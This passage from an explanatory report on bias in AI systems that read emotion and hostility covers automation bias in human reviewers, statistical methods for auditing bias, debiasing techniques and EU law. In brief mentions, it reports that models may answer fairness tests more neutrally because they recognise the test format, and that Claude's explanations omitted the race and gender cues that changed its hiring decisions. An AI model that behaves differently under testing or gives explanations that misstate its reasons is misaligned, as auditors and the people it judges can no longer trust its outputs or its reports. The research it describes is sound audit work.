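A shared model can also change who suffers from mistakes, even when the number of mistakes stays the same. Suppose a calm seller uses five marketplaces, each with a 15% chance of wrongly flagging her. In one case, five moderators make independent mistakes. In the other, all five marketplaces use the same model with the same settings, and she writes the same way on each.

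| | Five independent moderators | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average false flags per calm seller | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Calm sellers with no false flag | 44% | 85% |
| Calm sellers flagged on all five sites | 1 in 13,000 | 15% |

More sellers avoid false flags altogether with the shared model. But about one in seven is flagged everywhere, and if flags lead to suspension, those sellers have nowhere left to sell. If the model's errors depend on dialect, these sellers will disproportionately come from one group.

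The example exaggerates the contrast. Moderators share stereotypes, so their mistakes aren't fully independent, and marketplaces use different prompts and thresholds. But buying from different companies might not help much, because their models can share a bias, as those Törnberg tested did on dialect. The six models Schlegel and colleagues tested also agreed closely across 105 questions (0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Both results suggest that several organisations could misread the same person even without a shared supplier, though neither measures how often this happens.

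### Reviewers who follow a biased system

Many organisations rely on a person to catch such errors, and some laws require it. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected job applicants without human review. Their own experiment at the University of Washington tested whether human reviewers correct a biased system.

The researchers had 528 people in the United States screen résumés for 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three of five men to interview. Two were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, with equally good résumés. The fifth was unqualified, and the researchers dropped any round in which someone chose him. In the remaining rounds, participants therefore had to choose two men from one group and one from the other. The first round had no AI recommendations, and later rounds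 had simulated ones. Where these were moderately biased, the bias either matched what the researchers had measured in three real models or reversed it.

| Recommendations for high-status jobs | How often the system favoured White candidates | How often people did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% |
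| Only White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| No White candidates | 0% | 9% |

People resisted only the most extreme bias, and only slightly. Results were similar for low-status jobs. Neither hiring experience nor people's own racial associations made a clear difference. Even participants who called the recommendations poor followed them to some extent. When the advice excluded White candidates from high-status jobs, these participants favoured White candidates about 45 percentage points less often than with no advice.

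Because the candidates were equally good, participants saw no downside to following the system, and its advice was an easy way to break the tie. The study doesn't show that people would reject a clearly better candidate on a system's advice. But many judgments about emotion are also close to a tie. A curt message could come from an angry seller or a busy one, and a moderator who sees the label "anger" beside it has little reason to disagree.

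### Recommendations and warning flags

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) covers a task closer to judging emotion and intent. The researchers gave 438 clinicians and 516 other people eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants chose between sending medical help and calling the police, and were told to call the police only if they thought the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied the man's race and whether the summary presented him as Muslim.

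Some participants had no AI advice. Others saw the output of GPT-2, an early language model that the researchers had trained to be biased. This output appeared either as a recommendation to call the police or as a flag for risk of violence. The table shows how much the man's identity changed the odds of a police call. A value of 1 means no difference.

| Advice | Black man: clinicians | Black man: others | Muslim man: clinicians | Muslim man: others |
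|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 1.10 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Biased recommendation | 1.54 | 1.55 | 1.49 | 1.72 |
| Biased flag | 1.12 | 1.02 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

Only the four figures for biased recommendations differ significantly from 1. The biased system created a racial and religious gap that people had not shown on their own, and clinical expertise did little to prevent it. (The summaries stated race and religion openly, so, as Adam and colleagues acknowledge, participants may have been more careful than usual.)

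The flags seem much safer than the recommendations, which matters for systems that only display "anger" and don't advise a moderator to suspend someone. But the uncertainty ranges are wide, and for clinicians judging Black men, the flags could still have as large an effect as the recommendations. Non-experts also paid little attention to flags from an unbiased version of the model, so part of the protection came from ignoring the system. Clinicians did somewhat better because they followed the unbiased flags and not the biased ones.

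### Mistakes that outlast the system

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) used a task with a clear right answer. Participants looked at images of fictitious tissue samples made of dark and light cells and decided whether a patient had an invented disease based on which colour was more common. A simulated AI gave correct advice on most samples but was always wrong about those with 40% dark and 60% light cells. This error was systematic, as social bias is, though it didn't involve social groups.

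In the first experiment, 169 students judged ten of these problem samples. Students with the AI got 2.2 wrong on average, compared with 0.7 for those without it. Two more experiments, with about 200 people each, tested what happened after the AI was removed.

| Wrong answers on the problem samples | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's advice | 100% | 100% |
| People who had not yet used the AI | 6% | 7% |
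| People using the AI from the start | 35% | 37% |
| The same people after losing the AI | 18% | 33% |
| People using the AI after practising alone | not tested | 37% |

Human reviewers rejected nearly two-thirds of the AI's wrong advice, so review worked better than letting the AI decide. But the reviewers made five or six times as many errors on these samples as people working alone. Which comparison matters depends on whether the organisation would otherwise use the system without review or not use it at all.

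People kept making these errors after the AI was gone, and practising alone beforehand didn't protect them. When new samples had equal numbers of dark and light cells, people who had used the AI also tended to classify them in the direction of its error. Noticing mistakes wasn't enough to prevent this, as 81% of participants in Experiment 3 said they had noticed errors in the AI's advice. The experiments followed people only briefly afterwards, so they don't show whether the effect lasts for weeks.

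### Judging before seeing the model's answer

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) found that people became more biased in a task about emotion even though they recorded their own judgement before they saw the system's. Having reviewers record their judgement first may therefore not prevent this bias.

Researchers showed 50 people groups of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were more sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition model on those answers, and it amplified the bias, classifying groups as more sad 65% of the time.

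A new set of 50 people then judged 300 groups of faces. For each group, they gave a first answer, saw the model's answer and could then change their own. They changed it in about a third of disagreements. More importantly, their first answers drifted towards the model's. They answered "sad" 50% of the time before seeing any of the model's answers, and 61% of the time in the last block. People who saw other people's answers instead showed no similar drift.

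Part of the model's influence came from people believing that the answers came from an AI. People changed their answers in 17% of disagreements when the researchers presented the model's answers as a person's, and in 32% when the researchers presented human answers as an AI's.

Answering first may still help in each case, because the reviewer can't simply copy the model's answer. This experiment can't show whether it does, since everyone answered first. It does show that a reviewer's judgement may stop being independent after a few hundred cases. A marketplace comparing its model with human judgement should therefore include some people who have never used the model.

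The same kind of learning can also help people. In another task, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots went to the right, again before seeing an AI's answer. With an accurate AI, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. Glickman and Sharot found that people felt more influenced by the accurate AI than by a biased one, although both had influenced them equally.

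### Warnings and training

Some evidence supports warning people that an AI can make mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, repeated the tissue task with 175 students and changed only their description of the AI.

| What students read about the AI | Errors with the AI | Errors after losing it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
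| 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |

The figures are for the problem samples. The two statements mean the same thing, but mentioning errors seemed to make people more careful. The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The group that read about errors did significantly better than the uninformed group only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase, and the differences were not significant once the AI was gone. In a later experiment, a general warning also helped, but people who received it still made more errors than people who had no AI. Students who read nothing about accuracy still followed the AI's bad advice, even though they estimated its error rate at 22%, close to the true 17%.

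There is less support for bias training. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that bias "dropped 13%" when participants took an implicit association test before screening résumés. The study itself found an interaction between task order and job status, but none of the direct comparisons was significant. This is weak evidence that a five-minute test would reduce bias among an employer's reviewers.

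Emotional readings may be harder to review than any of these tasks. Anyone can count light and dark cells, but *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that some decisions have no settled right answer for reviewers to check a system against. A moderator who only rereads the seller's message also lacks the context the model lacked. Asking the seller what she meant would give the moderator new evidence, even if her answer might be self-serving. Reviewers in these experiments couldn't contact the person they were judging, so the results don't show how many more errors they would catch by asking.

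## How can bias be measured and reduced before adoption?

A deployer can detect a large bias with a few dozen well-labelled messages from each group, but detecting a small one takes more than a thousand. Reducing a bias is less certain than detecting it. Instructions to be fair often fail in realistic prompts, and removing names leaves dialect in the text. Editing a model's internal numbers has worked well in tests on hiring, but many deployers lack the access to the model that this requires.

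### A test in six steps

Suppose the marketplace is about to buy a system that flags hostile sellers. It could test the system in this order.

1. Fix the decision that the flag will inform. A flag that moves a message up a moderator's queue can tolerate more errors than one that suspends the seller. The decision also determines what to check, because a rule against threats concerns intention and not anger. The marketplace should set the largest gap between groups that it will accept now, before anyone has seen a result.
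2. Collect local examples. These should be a random sample of the marketplace's own messages, run through the full prompt that the product will use. Sellers can state their group in a voluntary survey, which is better than guessing it from their names.
3. Get labels from at least three ingroup annotators per message, who must not see the system's answer. Where possible, also ask the sellers what they felt and meant, and promise that their answers won't affect their accounts.
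4. Run swap tests on names, pronouns and dialect.
5. Compare false positives and missed cases by group. If the product shows a confidence score, check its calibration for each group too.
6. Repeat the test with reworded prompts, and again after every model update.

Labels are the most expensive part, and careful labelling takes training. For *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), Parikh and two students labelled how chatbots responded to pushy users in 50 conversations. Parikh had written the instructions, and the students had spent about 45 minutes going over them with a worked example, but agreement among the three was still only 0.46 out of 1. The marketplace could pilot its own instructions on 50 messages to see whether they are clear enough.

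A majority vote shouldn't settle a disagreement between ingroup annotators and outsiders about a message in African American English (AAE), because the outsiders may outnumber the people who know the dialect.

Software can swap names, but rewriting text in another dialect takes a translator who speaks both varieties. Other speakers of both should then check that the two versions mean the same thing and sound equally friendly. Otherwise, the marketplace might measure the effect of a difference in formality or tone that the translator introduced.

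Repeating the test takes little work once the labels exist, because only the model has to run again. The marketplace should keep the labelled messages out of its prompts and training data, or the system may do better on them than on new messages. It should also add new messages from time to time, because people's writing changes.

### Why paired texts need a paired test

A swap test produces two readings of the same message. Suppose the marketplace prepares 500 messages in both standard English and AAE, and the system gives these (invented) results.

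| | AAE version flagged | AAE version not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Standard version flagged | 60 | 12 |
| Standard version not flagged | 30 | 398 |

The system flags 72 of the standard versions (14.4%) and 90 of the AAE versions (18%). Both sets are versions of the same messages, so neither can contain more hostile messages by chance. A test that treats them as unrelated samples allows for that possibility, and its p-value of 0.12 makes the difference look like chance.

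McNemar's test uses only the messages whose reading changed. If dialect made no difference, a change in one direction would be as likely as a change in the other. With *b* changes one way and *c* the other way, the test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(30-12)^2}{30+12} = 7.7$$

The p-value is about 0.005, which is strong evidence that the system flags AAE more often.

As with the gender swaps, the 42 changes need a baseline, which the marketplace can get by rewording each message within the same dialect and counting how many readings change. If 38 change, 19 in each direction, the system is unstable as well as biased, and the instability alone might be a reason not to buy it.

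### How many messages are enough?

Comparing error rates between groups is different, because each group's messages come from different people and there are no pairs. The number of messages needed depends mostly on the size of the gap. To tell a false positive rate of *p*<sub>1</sub> from one of *p*<sub>2</sub>, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

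The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if there is no gap, the test will wrongly report one about 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so if the gap is real, the test will find it four times out of five. For SpanEmo's false positive rates on anger (60% in AAE and 25% in other tweets), the calculation is

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.1875 + 0.24)}{0.35^2} \approx 27.4$$

| False positive rates to tell apart | True negatives needed per group |
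|---|---|
| 25% and 60% | 28 |
| 5% and 15% | 138 |
| 25% and 30% | about 1,250 |

A true negative here is a message that really wasn't hostile. The formula is an approximation that gives slightly too low a number for small samples, and a common correction raises the 28 to 33. It also assumes that the messages are independent, so 28 messages from one seller would not be enough.

Measuring how often a system misses hostile messages takes far more messages, because most sellers aren't hostile. If the system detects 80% of hostile messages from one group and 60% from the other, the marketplace needs about 79 hostile messages per group to confirm the difference. If one message in ten is hostile, it has to label about 790 messages from each group to find that many.

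A small test that finds no significant gap is weak evidence of fairness. With 28 true negatives per group, a real difference between rates of 25% and 30% would be significant only about 7% of the time. The marketplace should therefore report the range of gaps that fit its data. A test that finds "no significant difference" could also fit a gap anywhere from 15 points in one direction to 25 points in the other, which is much less reassuring.

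### Small changes to the test can move the result

*Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (Gao and Kreiss, 2025) found that measured gender bias can depend heavily on the prompt's wording. The study gave six open models descriptions of physical attributes, such as long hair or a moustache, and measured the probability each model assigned to "he", "she" and "they". One prompt began "The word that immediately comes to mind when I hear" and then named the attribute. Another asked for a "gendered pronoun" instead of a word, and others turned the sentence into a question with an instruction.

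To compare two prompts, they added up the changes in the three probabilities and halved the total:

$$\text{shift} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{g}\left|P_1(g)-P_2(g)\right|$$

If "he" falls from 60% to 20%, "they" rises from 20% to 60% and "she" stays at 20%, the shift is 0.4. The average shift was about 0.5 for most of the models, but one version of Llama shifted much less. Prompts that mentioned gender or contained an instruction generally moved probability from "he" to "they".

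Some of this is unsurprising, since asking for a gendered pronoun is a different task from asking for a word. But Gao and Kreiss also made small changes to the prompts of two published gender bias tests, and the measured bias often shifted and sometimes reversed. They suggest that models have learned how text looks in fairness tests and respond with more neutral language. (They don't claim that the models are aware of being tested.)

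Measured bias also depends on how a test records answers. If the probability of "he" falls from 51% to 49%, a test that records only the top choice may show a complete reversal. In Gao and Kreiss's comparison, recorded choices shifted more than the underlying probabilities. A deployer whose product displays only the top label should still measure that label, because it is what will affect people.

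The marketplace would be safest testing the prompt its product will use, without adding any mention of fairness or gender. It should also write perhaps five to ten rewordings before the test and report the gap for each, because the average alone would be misleading if the gap ranged from 2 to 14 points.

### How a choice of model can reverse a conclusion

Prompt wording is one of many choices that can change a result. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such choices lead researchers to a wrong conclusion. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science, including emotion, politeness and hate speech, and tested 2,361 possible differences between two sets of texts. For example, they tested whether British Conservative manifestos took more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones.

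One study tested whether the difference in each comparison was statistically significant with human labels. It then repeated the analysis with labels from 18 models, using five to seven prompts per task.

| Wrong conclusion | At least one model and prompt produced it | How often GPT-4o produced it |
|---|---|---|
| A difference where human labels show none | 94.4% | 26% |
| No difference where human labels show one | 98.1% | 32% |
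| A significant difference in the opposite direction | 68.3% | 4% |

The 68.3% is what someone could achieve by searching roughly a hundred combinations, including some very small models. With a single model chosen in advance, reversals were much rarer, at 4% to 16% depending on the model. But even the best models led to some kind of wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and the smallest about 50%.

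These figures treat the human result as correct, although it comes from a limited sample and could be due to chance. Disagreements were especially common when a result was close to the significance threshold, where changing a few labels can determine whether it counts as significant. Baumann and colleagues report that their estimates stayed largely stable when they allowed for this. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may make fewer such mistakes.

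A bias audit compares two sets of texts, and its result can depend on the prompt. A vendor could try dozens of prompts, find one that shows no gap between groups, and truthfully report that result. Someone could also do this unintentionally by adjusting the prompt until the output looks right. The best protection is to choose the models, prompts and main comparison in advance, then publish the results for all of them.

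High accuracy alone doesn't prevent wrong conclusions. Baumann and colleagues found cases where a model's labels had an F1 score of 0.93 and still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. This can happen when the few mistakes fall mostly in one group. Good agreement among human annotators didn't predict fewer wrong conclusions either.

### Can the model stand in for an annotator?

A deployer may want to replace some of its human annotators with the model. An accuracy score can't easily show whether this is reasonable, because people also disagree with one another. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes comparing the model with each annotator in turn. The test needs at least three annotators and typically 50 to 100 texts.

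Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe label 100 messages. The test sets Ana's labels aside and checks, for each message, whether Ana or the model agrees better with Ben and Chloe. Say that the model does better on 16 messages, Ana does better on 12, and they tie on 72. Each message gets a score *d* of −1 if the model does better, +1 if Ana does, and 0 for a tie. The average is −0.04 and the standard deviation *s* is 0.53. The test statistic is

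$$t = \frac{\bar{d}-\varepsilon}{s/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{-0.04-0.10}{0.53/\sqrt{100}} = -2.64$$

The test is paired because Ana and the model labelled the same messages. A test statistic below about −1.66 is significant at the 5% level and counts as a "win" for the model against Ana. The procedure then repeats the test for Ben and Chloe, with a stricter threshold to allow for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

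The *ε* in the formula is an allowance for models being cheaper than people. Calderon and colleagues used 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. In this example the allowance decides the outcome, because without it *t* would be only −0.75. With an allowance of 0.2, the model would win even if Ana had done better on 16 messages and the model on 12.

That may be a fair trade-off when a researcher is sorting old newspaper articles. It's harder to defend when the marketplace saves money and wrongly flagged sellers are harmed. The allowance should be close to zero for decisions about individual people.

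In the original study, at least one of six models passed on nine of ten datasets with some form of prompt, but results depended on the details of the task. In one dataset, annotators judged ten aspects of the emotional support that chatbots gave queer young people. Every model passed on sensitivity, but none passed on four other aspects. The aspects where models struggled often required more emotional intelligence or an understanding of context.

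The original test works best when the same few people label many texts, but most companies don't collect labels that way. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts it for texts labelled by different people. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each text, replaces one with the model's label, and checks whether agreement falls by more than a small margin. About 100 texts were often enough. Across 20 datasets and 18 models, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations with step-by-step prompts, and in 95 when each model used its best prompt.

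All the models passed the test on restaurant review sentiment, but none passed on persuasion. On a dataset about loneliness, agreement between people was 0.90, and replacing one of the three human labels with a model's lowered it to 0.61 at best. Deployers therefore can't infer much about how a model will do on their own task from its success on someone else's.

A model can also pass a test overall but fail for one group. Omar and colleagues used chatbot conversations that people from 13 demographic groups had rated for safety. Four models passed when the test pooled everyone's ratings, but three of them failed against Latinx annotators' ratings when the researchers tested each group separately. This study grouped the people who rated the conversations, so the marketplace would also need to run the test separately on messages written by each group.

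Whether a model passes also depends on the quality of the human labels. In Parikh's study, four of six models passed against the original human labels. Parikh then reviewed the disagreements and corrected the labels, which raised agreement among the annotators from 0.46 to 0.79, and no single model passed against the corrected labels. The earlier passes weren't necessarily wrong, because one person's rulings had made the human labels more alike. But a model that does better than inconsistent annotators may not be good enough.

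The test can't detect a mistake that the annotators share with the model, which is its most serious limitation for measuring social bias. If Ana, Ben and Chloe all hear anger in ordinary AAE, a model that does the same will pass easily. Omar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their version too. The test can show whether a model is as good as a particular group of people, so its value for measuring dialect bias depends on using ingroup annotators.

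### Correcting a model's counts with a human sample

Sometimes a deployer needs only an overall figure, such as the share of messages that are angry, rather than judgments about individuals. It can then have the model label everything, have people label a random sample, and use the sample to measure and subtract the model's average error. Egami and colleagues developed this approach as design-based supervised learning, and Angelopoulos and colleagues developed a closely related method called prediction-powered inference.

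Let *f* be the model's label for a message, with 1 for angry and 0 for not angry, and let *y* be the human label. With *N* messages in total and *n* in the human sample, the simplest version of the estimate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in \text{sample}} (y_i - f_i)$$

The first part is the model's count, and the second is its average error in the sample. Suppose the marketplace has 10,000 messages from each group, and people label a random 200 from each. (The numbers are invented.)

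| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Angry according to the model, all 10,000 | 12% | 30% |
| Angry according to the model, sample of 200 | 11% | 32% |
| Angry according to people, same 200 | 10% | 13% |
| Average error to correct | −1 point | −19 points |
| Corrected estimate | 11% | 11% |
| Margin of error, corrected estimate | ±3 points | ±6 points |
| Margin of error, human labels alone | ±4 points | ±5 points |

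The model makes Group B look more than twice as angry as Group A, but the corrected estimates are the same for both groups. The marketplace has to correct each group separately, because subtracting the same average error from both would leave the 18-point gap unchanged.

In Group A, where the model is rarely wrong, adding its labels makes the estimate more precise than using the human sample alone. In Group B, the model makes so many errors that adding its labels makes the estimate slightly less precise. Some versions of the method reduce this problem by giving the model's labels less weight when they are unreliable. (The margins assume that the model wrongly flagged 5 messages and missed 3 in Group A's sample, and wrongly flagged 42 and missed 4 in Group B's.)

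The sample doesn't have to give every message the same chance of selection, but the marketplace must know those chances. Design-based supervised learning replaces each model label with

$$\tilde{y}_i = f_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}(y_i - f_i)$$

and averages the results. *R* is 1 if a person labelled the message and 0 otherwise, and *π* is the chance that the message would be in the sample. A message with a 1 in 50 chance therefore has its error counted 50 times, to stand in for the messages that nobody checked. The method fails if people label only the messages that the system flagged, because the others then had no chance of selection and nobody can estimate how many angry ones the system missed.

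Baumann and colleagues tested corrections of this kind on their social science comparisons. Simply mixing human and model labels produced false differences in 30% to 38% of cases where none existed. The corrections reduced this rate substantially, and one reached the intended 5% with 100 human labels, but they missed real differences much more often, by up to 60 percentage points. Using 1,000 human labels and no model gave the best results overall, with wrong conclusions in about 20% of cases. These results strongly support spending money on human labels first, although an accurate model can still help when people can label only very few texts.

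Correcting the total doesn't change how the system treats individual sellers. The marketplace would know that 11% of Group B's messages are angry, but the system would still flag 30% of them. Like the annotator test, the correction also inherits any bias in the human labels, so labels from people outside the group could shift the count towards a stereotype.

### Telling a model to ignore the group

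The easiest remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt, such as "do not let race or gender influence your answer". This takes minutes to write and can be used with any model.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested four instructions against bias in hiring decisions. In a simple test, where a model read a résumé and decided whether to interview the candidate, the instructions kept racial differences in interview rates close to zero. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With the same instructions, interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points between racial groups.

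With details about Meta, for example, the gap for the model Mistral Small rose from about 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models had to reason first, then returned when the prompt also asked for only the top 10% of candidates. (For this last condition, an older Claude model replaced Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected almost everyone.)

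In every case where a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The researchers suspected that phrases about diversity in Meta's description caused the bias, but it remained when they removed those phrases. An audit that tested only for discrimination against Black candidates would have missed this bias.

The models' reasoning did not reveal the bias. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the candidate's apparent race or gender differed, but none of its explanations mentioned race or gender.

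These experiments concern hiring, but we have little reason to expect instructions to work better for emotion. Herbert and colleagues found that telling Mistral to disregard gender bias made no clear difference, and Kondapally and colleagues found that naming a dialect could make bias worse. An instruction is easy to add, so it may be worth trying, but the marketplace should test it in the full prompt and be prepared to remove it.

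### Why dialect survives the removal of names

Another simple remedy is to remove group cues before the model processes the text. Software can replace "Lakisha" with "the seller" and "she" with "they". If it finds every name and pronoun, those words can no longer affect the model's interpretation. The drawbacks are moderate, since the software will miss some cues and may make it harder to tell who said what in a long conversation.

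Other details can still reveal a person's group. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from résumés and added one line saying that the candidate belonged to a university's alumni network. The university was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, which have mostly White students. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black universities. Differences in prestige or other features of the universities could have contributed to this gap, but removing the models' internal signal for race greatly reduced it, which suggests that race was at least part of the cause.

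Dialect is harder to remove because it runs through a message's verbs, negatives, vocabulary and word order. If a buyer writes "He be cancelling on people", deleting the buyer's name leaves every feature of African American English (AAE) in place. In the matched guise experiments, a single such feature was enough to evoke stereotypes.

The marketplace could have software translate the message into standard English first, but a translation can change the meaning. The habitual "be" means that the seller cancels regularly. A careless translation, "He is cancelling on people", would turn a complaint about a pattern into a complaint about one occasion. The translator would also have to interpret tone, which is where models make mistakes with AAE. If it turns friendly swearing into formal anger, it introduces the same bias at an earlier step, where nobody is checking for it.

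A company that removes cues still needs to record people's groups for the audit. If it deletes this information everywhere, it can't compare error rates across groups and will find it difficult to show whether removing the cues worked.

### Fine-tuning on swapped examples

Fine-tuning changes the model itself. The developer takes a message, makes versions that differ only in the group cue, gives them all the same label, and trains the model further on these examples. This is meant to teach the model that the cue shouldn't affect the answer.

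Training a model to label both versions of a message the same way should work best for the cues that differ between the versions. Pairs that swap Emily for Lakisha do little to teach a model to treat "He be cancelling" like "He keeps cancelling", so dialect needs its own pairs. Those pairs also need trustworthy labels. If people who don't speak the dialect have labelled a harmless message as angry, the model will learn to make the same mistake on both versions.

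Fine-tuning requires writing and checking the pairs, paying for the training, and repeating much of this when the supplier replaces the model. Some suppliers don't allow it. The evidence on emotion labels is also limited. Herbert and colleagues' fine-tuned model gave men and women more even totals, but the experiment used one small model and 100 captions and didn't involve dialect.

### Editing the model's internal numbers

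Karvonen and Marks instead tried to make the model's internal signal for race or gender the same for everyone. Race and gender, like the emotions that Anthropic studied, can correspond to directions in a model's internal numbers. The researchers ran the model on texts about, for example, Black and White people and averaged its internal numbers for each group. The difference between the two averages, after some rescaling, gave a direction for race.

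While the model reads a new text, the software measures how far each internal list of numbers *v* lies along that direction *u*. It then moves the list to *b*, the midpoint between the two groups:

$$v' = v - (\langle v,u\rangle - b)\,u$$

Suppose the texts about White people average 3 along the direction and those about Black people average 1, so the midpoint is 2. The software subtracts 0.8 from a résumé that measures 2.8 and adds 0.9 to one that measures 1.1. Both end up at 2, and everything else about them stays the same. The software makes this change at every token and in every layer.

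In the realistic hiring prompts, the edit reduced the gaps for all four open models tested, usually to less than 1 percentage point and always to less than 2.5. The researchers had calculated the directions from short artificial texts, but the edit also worked on real résumés and on the university test, where no name indicated the person's race. The evidence for this edit is much stronger than the evidence for any instruction.

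The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, by only 0.1 points for Mistral Small but by 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. Deleting the direction entirely, a simpler method, damaged the Gemma 3 models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers. A deployer also needs access to the model's internal numbers, which ordinary online services for commercial models don't provide.

Karvonen and Marks considered only two races and two genders, and they didn't test dialect or emotion labels. A direction for race calculated from names might miss dialect altogether. Tonneau and colleagues found that OLMo 2 never predicted that AAE writers were Black, but its answers still changed with their dialect. Researchers could try to calculate a direction for dialect from matched texts instead. But if a model also uses that direction to process the grammar, removing it could make the model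 interpret AAE less accurately.

The marketplace has to rerun the whole test after trying any remedy and check both groups' error rates as well as the gap between them, because a remedy could close the gap by making the system worse for the group it used to treat better.

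## Which uses does the law restrict, and what rules should govern the rest?

The European Union bans employers and schools from using AI to infer emotions from faces, voices and other bodily data, but the ban probably doesn't cover written text. A California law will cover employees' written messages from 1 January 2027. Neither law gives much protection to customers or marketplace sellers, so an organisation that wants to interpret their messages has to set most of the limits itself.

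### The European ban

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, sorts uses of AI by risk and bans a few. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Authorities could not enforce the ban until 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports that the ban also covers recruitment and probation periods.

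The Act's definition of an emotion recognition system covers only systems that use biometric data, which is data about a person's body or physical behaviour. The clause that contains the ban does not mention biometric data, but the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) apply the same limit to it. Their examples of permitted uses include software that analyses an article's text to determine its tone. The Commission's reason, that written words are not biometric data, would also apply to a worker's emails. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that the guidelines are non-binding, so a court could still read the ban more broadly.

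An employer cannot legally infer that a worker is angry from how she types, because the guidelines treat keystroke patterns as biometric, but it can probably infer anger from what she types. An app that judged a cashier's warmth from her voice would fall under the ban, but the vendor could argue that the ban no longer applied if the app gave a language model only a transcript of her speech. The evidence on bias gives no reason to think the transcript is safer, since the dialect experiments used only text.

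### High-risk systems and the duty to tell people

Outside work and education, the Act permits emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk. High-risk systems must meet requirements such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed these requirements from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including hiring tools.

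A system on the market before December 2027 is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Vendors therefore have a reason to start selling before the deadline, and a buyer can't assume that a product on sale in 2028 meets the requirements.

A tool that interprets only text isn't an emotion recognition system under the Act's definition, but it can still be high-risk because the Act's high-risk list also covers recruitment and the evaluation of workers. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* explains that, under the draft, a system can count as high-risk if its output heavily influences such decisions, even when a manager formally makes them. Software that ranked employees by how hostile their emails sounded would probably qualify.

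The Act also requires deployers to tell people when they are exposed to emotion recognition. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, this duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and deployers must give notice no later than a person's first encounter with the system. Another law firm, Stephenson Harwood, points out that giving notice doesn't make a banned use lawful. The duty to give notice depends on the same biometric definition, so it seems to leave out tools that label only written chats. Data protection law still requires companies to tell people how they use their personal data.

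Some organisations and individuals asked the European Commission to extend the ban to other sensitive areas, such as migration. In its 2026 report, the Commission saw no immediate need to do so, because there was no empirical evidence that the high-risk rules would fail to protect people's rights. That is a weak reason, since those rules had not yet begun to apply.

### Using sensitive data to find bias

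To compare error rates between groups, a deployer has to know who belongs to which group. EU law restricts the processing of data about ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, among other things. (Gender and age are not on this list, so a comparison of men and women is legally simpler.)

The original Act made an exception for bias testing, but only for providers of high-risk systems, meaning the companies that develop them. The 2026 amendment extends the exception to deployers and to providers of other AI systems. The processing must be strictly necessary to detect or correct bias that could harm people or lead to unlawful discrimination.

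Under these conditions, the organisation must limit access to the data, delete it once the bias is corrected, and record why other data, including artificial data, would not be enough. Swap tests can use invented messages, so they don't need anyone's real ethnicity. A deployer that wants to use real data could argue that swap tests don't show how often the system wrongly flags real people in each group. The ban on other parties accessing the data could also make it difficult to hire an outside auditor. The amendment allows deployers to run these tests but doesn't require them to.

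### California's ban covers written messages

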